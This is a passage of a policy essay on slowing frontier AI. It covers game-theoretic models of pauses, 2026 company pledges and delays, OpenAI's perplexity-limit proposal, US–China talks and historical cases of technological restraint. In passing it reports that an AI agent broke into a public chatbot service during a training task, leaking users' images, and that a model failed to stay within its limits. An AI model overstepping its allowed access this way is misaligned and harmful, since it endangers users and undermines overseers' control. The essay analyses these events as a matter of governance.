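In the middle range everything turns on trust. If a developer believes its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is the better bet when

3*p* − (1 − *p*) > *p*(4 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*),

which simplifies to *p* > 2 − *c*. At *c* = 1.1 the developer has to be more than 90 per cent sure of its rival. At 1.5 it needs 50 per cent, and at 1.9 only 10. Growing reluctance therefore makes a joint pause easier well before it is strong enough to produce one unaided, and good verification can make up for weaker reluctance.

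Verification can also change the payoffs. If developers could detect cheating within days and resume their own work, cheating would bring little gain and do little harm to the rival. Suppose the payoff for continuing alone falls from 4 to 2, and the payoff for pausing alone rises from −1 to 0. Neither developer then has a reason to break a joint pause, even if *c* is zero. They might still never start one, because a developer that expects its rival to continue does better by continuing too.

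The outcome is very different when only one developer is reluctant. Its rival, which has no reluctance, continues regardless. The reluctant developer then compares 1 − *c* with −1. If *c* is below 2, it continues as well, and its reluctance has no visible effect. If *c* is above 2, it pauses and gets −1, while the rival gets 4. Reluctance then changes who leads, but somebody still builds the machine, which is the outcome the West Point audience feared.

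A law can impose the same *c* on several developers at once. A statute with heavy enough penalties could raise *c* above 2 for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together, so none of them would lose ground to the others. It would not reach a company in China. One government can therefore deal with competition between its own companies, but dealing with competition between countries takes at least two governments.

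The West Point cadets, though, compared an American AI+ with a Chinese one as if each government would control its own. If neither could control it, neither would gain anything by being first, and evidence of this would raise *c* in both countries. A machine that might kill everyone is as much a reason for restraint in Beijing as in Washington. But both governments would have to believe this, because one that thought its own engineers had solved the control problem would still want to race.

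### Close races and crowded ones

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race among several teams, none of which can refuse to build. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety makes a team slower, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity.

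Suppose two teams each know the other's capability. The trailing team can win only by being less careful than the leader by more than the leader's lead, Δ. It prefers that gamble to losing whenever the leader's safety is above Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so the leader can be no safer than Δ/*e* (up to a maximum of 1) without provoking it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the chance of avoiding disaster is 20 per cent. If enmity is 0.4, the chance is 50 per cent, and at 0.2 or less the leader can be completely safe. Teams that hate each other less can therefore be more careful, even if neither gets any slower.

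Extra teams can make disaster more likely, since they tend to narrow the gap between the leading teams. The danger can also grow as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that finds a rival close behind cuts corners. A scheme for slowing AI could easily reveal both whether a rival has stopped, which was helpful to know in the two-developer game, and how strong that rival is, which may do harm.

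The model also implies that a careful developer can sometimes make disaster less likely by dropping out. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. The leader is 0.1 ahead, so the chance of avoiding disaster is 10 per cent. If the leader withdraws, the next team is 0.4 ahead of the last and the chance rises to 40 per cent. But if the last team had been at 0.85, the leader's withdrawal would have cut the chance to 5 per cent. Several American companies are now within months of one another, so the second case is probably closer to the current situation.

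All this depends on strong assumptions: that the first team to finish takes everything, that safety work always slows development, and that no government intervenes. If careful work also made models more useful, or if several companies could share the market, the pressure to cut corners would be weaker.

Even without rivalry, a group can do what most of its members think unwise. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the most optimistic decides for all. Suppose each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a dangerous system as safe. The chance that somebody builds it is then 41 per cent with five developers and 65 per cent with ten. Real developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors are not independent, and the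 true figures for several developers would be lower.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### What the companies gave up in 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

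In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. InfoCom, drawing on a TechCrunch report, connects the pause to a series of security incidents. In one of them, an AI agent got into a public chatbot service during a training task and users' images leaked. So OpenAI was partly repairing something that had already gone wrong. TechCrunch had to ask the company whether the pause was still in force, so rivals deciding whether to hold back probably can't tell on their own either.

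OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its set limits in internal tests. Shelving a product costs revenue but does not necessarily slow research. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the chart OpenAI published on 22 November included GPT-6.2 and a later internal model.

AI companies have kept releasing models amid calls for a slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models while calling for a slowdown themselves, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

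On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

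Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (Freedom Bunker). Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. The American companies could therefore all pause for six weeks together and stay ahead of China, but a company that pauses alone may lose its place to another American company.

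Companies announced several things at once that autumn, and news reports often confused what the companies had done with what they wanted everyone to do.

| | Done or begun | Proposed for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some training and evaluation in September; shelved a release; published figures on its models' progress | Shared limits on capability, which can rise over time; proof of adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold |
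| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks; put general releases on hold; adopted a 14-day waiting period; gave outside evaluators access inside the company | Laws requiring risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators; a waiting period of 60 to 90 days; power to block training or deployment |

The waiting periods apply to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of models. For 14 days after training a frontier model, Anthropic will not let it work on future models, except for safety work. Asianet Newsable reports that this policy has begun, but InfoCom describes it as a planned trial. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

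Suppose that every 90 days a company produces a model good enough to speed up its research. A 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 16 per cent, and probably by less, since older models would keep working in the meantime. A 90-day wait would at most double it. But if automation cut the cycle to ten days, a 90-day wait would make it ten times as long. The rule would therefore slow development relatively little at today's speed, and most if AI began to improve itself very quickly. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Gupta) reports that Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod", after the device that limits the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

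### A limit that everyone could measure

To agree on a limit, AI developers need a common way to measure it. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), with lower scores meaning better predictions. He wants developers to agree on levels they won't pass until they can understand and monitor AI better, for example with a successor to the tools that check a model's step-by-step reasoning. He thinks AI could help produce many rapid, fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and that monitoring would probably not keep up (Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026)).

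OpenAI published its own scores, which The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports as logarithms. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company began to get solutions to open mathematical problems with a model that scored about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further "transformative" abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 per cent, GPT-4 gave it 40 per cent and the 0.76 model 47 per cent. Pachocki's range starts at about 50 per cent. Small differences in score can separate very different machines, so a limit would need precise measurement.

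The measure currently lacks precision. Developers use different training and test data, and OpenAI's scores come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot examine. Microsoft's AI chief says that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*).

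A more serious problem is that models can improve without their perplexity falling. Thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason step by step. A limit set in 2023 just past GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and would combine perplexity with other measurements, but those would also need agreement.

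Perplexity has an advantage over the training compute threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. A company that trains more efficiently can build a better model without using more compute, and perplexity would reflect at least part of the gain. An employee of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, made this argument in a personal capacity and considers perplexity a much better measure than compute alone.

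Pachocki accepted that publishing the scores gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Armstrong and his co-authors would also have seen a risk to the public, because a rival that learns it is close behind may take less care over safety. For now, rivals can use the scores to judge OpenAI's strength but not whether it is holding back. That could change if developers agreed on a common test that outsiders could run.

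On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further by proposing limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, which society could raise as safeguards and human abilities improve. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. In 2023 the two of them and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, had argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then (Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*). OpenAI's leaders now profess a conditional form of disinclination, which Chalmers could only imagine.

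They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference from Anthropic's plan is who decides. OpenAI would rely on an agreement among the companies, and Amodei on the law. He welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, but a company could accept the measure without accepting any limit. In the United States, competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so even a voluntary limit might need the government's approval.

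In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. But the wording leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is, and OpenAI has not stopped competing with Anthropic.

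### Why would a company ask for limits?

Anthropic's shares rose by about 9 per cent on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, though other news may have contributed. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September, some readers called it marketing for the flotation.

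In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that restraint can benefit a company. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

If Amodei is right, the payoffs change. Suppose recruits and customers reward a developer that pauses alone, so that it gets 0 instead of −1. Even this fairly small reward would make pausing the better choice for any *c* above 1, whatever the rival does, and the range in which trust matters would disappear. But Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, and it concerns safety practices that require a much smaller sacrifice than stopping.

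A race to the top may also speed AI up. Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic also draws others into a race to superintelligence, which is a bad trade if even the best safety standards from the race to the top are not enough. The evidence so far is inconclusive. Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of access for outside evaluators, but no major rival has announced that it will match Anthropic's six-week delay.

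Other critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that only large companies can afford. Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded a video start-up, complained that the proposals would let established companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also objected that Amodei had not explained who would restrain the officials with the power to block a model (Freedom Bunker).

A draft bill that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices earlier in the autumn is better evidence of its intentions than guesses about its motives. The draft would let a federal court suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic đề xuất cơ chế đình chỉ các mô hình AI*). No other federal body could halt the model's development or use. By the time anyone could prove an imminent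 risk to a judge, the model would presumably already exist. The essay of 30 November calls for more, including a power to block training itself when capability has outpaced safeguards.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because some ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company circulating a bill shows what it would settle for. Both could be true. Anthropic's next draft for Congress should show whether the company is lobbying for the power to block training or only writing about it.

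Representative Casar, by contrast, responded to the November essay by renewing his call for a ban, and AI safety experts argued that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). A strict law could still be useful if a company supported it for selfish reasons. A company that profits from a binding limit has good reason to comply, while a new chief executive could drop a voluntary limit that the company had accepted out of conscience.

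### The United States and China

Amodei's position on China has stayed close to the West Point audience's. In January he argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies (Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*). In November he still called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. He wants the United States to stop sending chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese remote access to data centres and protect the details of American models. A longer lead would then let American companies slow down without falling behind.

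This could work for a time, but it makes an agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's September proposals as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should agree to slow down while the other side is trying to keep it behind. Amodei's plan also includes cooperation with authoritarian governments where possible, though he accepts that it would be hard to check whether they kept their word (Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*).

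At a summit in late September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House says "super intelligence" where Beijing says "AI". The next exchange was due by November. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)).

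The agreement does not limit what either country may build. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

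The incident channel could still affect reluctance on both sides. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the two countries would be likely to use the channel if an AI agent broke into websites in either one. A government that learned of several such cases abroad would have better evidence that the problem is not careless American companies, and might take the danger at home more seriously. In the game above, that would raise *c* for both players at once. But Triolo adds that each country would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on what counts as serious.

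The arms-race objection also depends on China racing, and the evidence for that is mixed. McGuire says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Its government set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, has said he wants to build human-level AI. But the government's 2025 "AI Plus" plan is mostly about spreading existing kinds of AI through industry and public services, and it sets targets for adoption. A country can try hard to catch up in a profitable technology without being determined to build superintelligence at any risk.

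How fast China moves may also depend on how fast the United States does. Amodei wants stricter measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Such measures would make little sense unless rivals gained a good deal from American models. Chinese developers also learn which methods work by watching the leaders. If American companies slowed down, these developers would have less to copy, so they would probably close the gap more slowly than if the two sides worked in isolation. People who say that any American pause would hand the lead to China usually assume that China's speed is fixed.

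Even a fixed lead leaves some room to pause. If American developers are six to twelve months ahead and all of them pause for three months, they would still be three to nine months ahead. A year-long pause would use up the whole lead. Reluctance confined to the United States could therefore delay AI by months, if it restrained all the leading American companies together. For a longer pause, the US government would need either an agreement it could verify or a willingness to come second.

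## Has public reluctance stopped other technologies?

Public reluctance has helped to delay several technologies for decades, but rarely on its own. It was the main reason Austria rejected nuclear power and Europe rejected genetically modified (GM) crops. In other well-known cases, high costs, weak demand or the caution of experts mattered at least as much. Most of the technologies that were delayed for long also had a good substitute, which smarter-than-human AI may not have.

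### Does everything feasible get built?

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectured that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He called this the technological completion conjecture. He argued that neglecting one line of research only postpones the result, because progress elsewhere makes the neglected work easier until a tiny effort is enough to finish it.

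Bostrom allowed that the conjecture might be false. Some possible capability might be too difficult for anyone ever to reach. Or people might be able to develop the only technology that provides a capability but never do so, as would happen with superintelligence if they were permanently unwilling to build it.

The conjecture is hard to test against history because it has no deadline, so a delay of 50 or 500 years is compatible with it. It also concerns capabilities rather than particular machines. A country that rejects nuclear power but burns coal still has electricity, so its choice is not evidence against the conjecture.

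Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people pursue very few of the technologies they could. Nobody builds a machine that is useless to its owner, and she thinks an AI that would probably destroy its makers is such a machine. In her view, people might still build one by mistake, but no deep economic force would push them to.

She also listed valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. For example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Economic incentives can be surprisingly weak even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing hundreds of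 thousands of Americans a year.

Grace and Bostrom can both be right, because Bostrom wrote about whether people will get a capability and Grace wrote about how soon. She criticises the habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay.

The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint* (Maas 2022) notes that governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

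AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower test. A case counts only if somebody could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because it would harm others. This excludes projects that people dropped because of cost, and the main difficulty in judging the cases below is telling whether cost was the reason.

### Nuclear power in Austria and the United States

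Austria's parliament voted unanimously to build a nuclear plant, and construction began at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in 1972. Protests grew from 1974, led by left-wing groups and a geology professor, Alexander Tollmann. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky could not win over enough opposition members of parliament to start the finished plant, so he called a referendum (*Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, hdgö, Austria's national museum of contemporary history).

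On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted by 1,606,308 to 1,576,839 against starting the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant (Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant's *The year 1978*). Parliament banned nuclear power the following month. The plant had cost about a billion euros in today's currency by the time its owners agreed to liquidate the company in 1985 (Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant's *After the referendum*).

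High costs and weak demand cannot explain this decision, because the owners had already spent most of the money and the economic argument favoured switching the plant on. Party politics may explain part of it. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and the opposition People's Party, which had supported nuclear power, turned against the plant. According to PLAGE, an Austrian anti-nuclear group, even many anti-nuclear campaigners found it plausible that this "Kreisky effect" had decided the vote. If 1 per cent of No voters had voted Yes, the plant would have opened.

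The refusal has lasted 48 years. Kreisky and his successors looked for ways to revive the plant until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 made that politically impossible. A coal-fired power station opened nearby in 1987 and used the power lines meant for Zwentendorf.

In the United States, no company started building a nuclear reactor between 1977 and 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reports that annual reactor orders fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 and the public fear that people often blame for the gap.

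Utilities had good financial reasons to stop ordering nuclear plants. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter in a 1984 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, shows that growth in electricity demand fell from 7.1 per cent a year in the 1960s and early 1970s to 2.6 per cent in the following decade. After adjusting for inflation, nuclear plants due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those completed in 1971, while the cost of coal plants only tripled. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found in *Three Mile Island* that 40 per cent of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

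Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island stopped the American reactor fleet from growing. Reactor orders fell before the accident, which counts against them, but public opposition could already have been making reactors more expensive. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety regulation, much of it a response to public outcry. Building fewer plants also gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. But Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, point out that costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. Public reluctance probably did more to prolong the American pause in reactor building than to start it.

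Demand for electricity is now helping to revive nuclear power. *The Death of Anti-Nuclearism*, from the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, reports that energy shortages and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the public more supportive of nuclear power. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) reports that technology companies that need electricity for data centres are among the main backers of an American revival.

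### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) soya reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. After that, people had little trust in official assurances about food. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against GM food, supermarkets removed it from their own-brand products, and several governments blocked new approvals. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004.

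The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU's delay in approving GM crops had broken trade rules. The EU had already begun approving imports again, but European farmers still grow only one GM crop, a maize approved in 1998 and planted mostly in Spain. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous, and more than half of them have done so. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to relax the rules for some gene-edited plants, which may partly end a refusal that has lasted 28 years.

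Public refusal was the main obstacle to GM crops in Europe, since farmers elsewhere found the same crops profitable and European scientific advisers had judged many of them safe. But shoppers gave up little by refusing, because the first GM crops made weeds and insects easier to control and offered nothing to the people eating them. Europeans have also continued to import large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, and the meat and milk from those animals need no GM label.

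Europe's refusal did not stop the technology elsewhere. By 2019 farmers were growing GM crops on about 190 million hectares, mainly in the Americas.

### Scientists who paused their own research

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. Researchers kept to the moratorium until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules that still barred the most dangerous experiments.

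This caution came from experts, and most of the public had barely heard of the research. The public became involved in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for about seven months. A panel of residents then recommended letting it continue under additional rules.

Scientists ended the wider pause by finding ways to contain the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They then relaxed the rules as work continued without the accidents they had feared. In 1982 US regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria. The moratorium worked because the people who could do the experiments knew one another and expected to resume them soon, so it is a poor precedent for stopping a technology for decades.

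Expert restraint can also end quickly. Climate scientists long avoided research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate by methods such as spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. According to AI Impacts, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

### Cloned and gene-edited humans

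Opposition to cloning humans was immediate and almost universal after Scottish scientists announced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. President Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning within weeks, and dozens of countries later outlawed the practice. In a 2001 Gallup poll, 88 per cent of Americans called it morally wrong. In the 29 years since Dolly, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person.

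But cloning was difficult and few people wanted it. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and scientists did not clone monkeys by the same method until 2018. Infertile couples could already use in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The public has therefore never faced much pressure to accept cloning.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third child was born from the same project, but nobody else has credibly announced such a birth. Grace counts this as evidence that countries can hold back without an explicit agreement, even when going ahead might make them more competitive.

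The case also shows that a broad consensus can do little to stop one determined person. He Jiankui broke the norm about six years after scientists invented the editing tool he used. The damage was limited to three children, and the authorities could punish him afterwards. Someone who broke a norm against building superintelligence might do far more harm and leave nobody able to punish them.

As with cloning, alternatives have kept demand for embryo editing low. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. But demand may be growing. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

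### The American supersonic airliner

People living under the flight path could judge supersonic aircraft for themselves. In 1964 the US government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for six months to see how residents would react to sonic booms, and 27 per cent said they could never learn to live with them. The physicist William Shurcliff organised a national campaign against the planned American supersonic airliner, and environmental groups joined it. The government was paying most of Boeing's development costs, so opponents needed to win only one vote on funding. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding.

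Britain and France went ahead with Concorde. Airlines put only 14 into service and retired the last in 2003, so an American version would probably have lost money too. Public objections contributed to the weak demand, however. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles.

President Trump ordered regulators to repeal that ban in June 2025. By then, engineers had designs that were expected to produce quieter booms. The United States has still not produced a supersonic airliner, 55 years after the vote.

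### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. The public had been uneasy about the army's chemical and biological programmes since the previous year, when thousands of sheep in Utah died after a nearby nerve gas test. But Nixon's advisers also had military reasons for giving up the weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs were unreliable on a battlefield. Further American research could also show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

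The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the leak in 1992. The treaty has no inspectors, and Soviet citizens could not have objected to a programme they knew nothing about.

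The United States has refrained from developing biological weapons for 57 years, but the Soviet Union kept developing them for about two decades after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The American government could tolerate the risk of being cheated because its security did not depend on having these weapons. Governments that believe superintelligence will determine who holds power would find that risk much harder to accept.

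### What the lists leave out

A list of stopped technologies cannot show how often public reluctance works, because it omits those that spread despite opposition. For example, religious leaders and some doctors objected to IVF before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, but IVF is now routine.

The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel to AI. In October 1949 the scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against developing it. They included some of the people best able to build it. But the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and three months later President Truman ordered the work to continue for fear of falling behind. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952.

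Nobody has counted how many technologies people have seriously opposed, so Maas's 160 cases don't give a success rate. The rate would be 32 per cent if people had opposed 500 technologies, and about 3 per cent if they had opposed 5,000. The 160 may also be too many, since Maas says that a lot of them need much more investigation. For instance, he includes the decline of early electric cars, partly because American buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries explain the decline at least as well.

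AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists 14 cases in which people did not pursue a technology despite an apparent incentive, three of which the group has investigated. Even those three are uncertain, because the people who could develop a technology may not be the ones who benefit from it. One of the three is the failure to speed up covid vaccine trials by deliberately infecting volunteers. Earlier vaccines could have saved many lives, but AI Impacts doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from them.

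Maas describes a bias in the other direction. People remember the weapons that governments built better than those they rejected, which get little mention in histories or remain in secret files. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project was never feasible, when officials dropped it because of the risks or a treaty.

These biases matter less to Grace's claim than to a forecast. Zwentendorf is a well-documented case of people giving up a valuable technology, and one such case is enough to refute the idea that they never do. But it provides very little evidence of how likely people are to give up a technology as valuable as AI.

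### How does smarter-than-human AI compare?

The table gives rough judgements on five features that could make restraint easier or harder. "So far" means the delay continues, at least in part.

| Technology | Delay | Capable actors | Value to those holding back | Substitutes | Ease of checking | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, Austria | 48 years so far | One national project | Moderate | Coal, hydropower | Easy | None in Austria |
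| Nuclear power, US | 36 years without new starts | Dozens of utilities | High | Coal, gas | Easy | Three Mile Island |
| GM crops, Europe | 28 years so far | Several seed companies | Moderate | Ordinary crops | Fairly easy | None confirmed |
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months; longer for some experiments | Many laboratories | High | None | Hard | None |
| Human cloning | 29 years so far | Few at first, more now | Low | IVF | Hard before birth | Failed animal pregnancies |
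| Heritable gene editing | No births known outside one project | Many laboratories | Low so far | Embryo screening | Hard before birth | Three edited children |
| US supersonic airliner | 55 years so far | A few manufacturers | Low | Ordinary jets | Easy | Sonic booms |
| Biological weapons | US: 57 years so far; USSR: none until 1992 | Many governments | Low for nuclear powers | Nuclear weapons | Very hard | Rare, often secret |
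| Smarter-than-human AI | – | A few companies, mainly in the US and China | Very high if controllable | Less capable AI | Mixed | Break-ins by AI agents |

Few companies can train frontier models, so AI looks more like supersonic airliners than gene editing. A government needs to restrain only a handful of organisations at first, though more will be able to train such models as computing gets cheaper. But restraint by only some countries, which was good enough for nuclear power, might be useless for superintelligence. Austrian voters could get most of what they wanted by keeping a reactor off the Danube, even while other countries kept building reactors, because distant ones threatened them less. AI Impacts notes that people generally expect two nuclear plants to be about twice as risky as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

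AI Impacts expects companies to find it easier to profit from AI than from nuclear power or geoengineering. Maas observes that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses until the end, whereas AI developers can sell each new model. Grace replies that a machine its owner cannot control has no value to the owner. This is correct, but as in the two-developer game, only developers who believe they would lose control have this reason to hold back.

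Approval systems have held back valuable products despite such incentives. AI Impacts suggests this happens because people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something good. The department proposed in the Sanders–Casar bill might become cautious for the same reason.

**Substitutes.** The comparison is least encouraging here. Every technology in the table that was delayed for decades had a fairly good alternative, and the one valuable technology without an alternative returned within months. Less capable AI might be a substitute for many purposes. A hospital may want a program that designs drugs and have no use for one that can also run a country. But a general who expects to face a superintelligent enemy would not accept a less capable program. Bostrom's conjecture also applies more directly to AI than to nuclear power, because greater-than-human intelligence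 is itself the capability people would give up.

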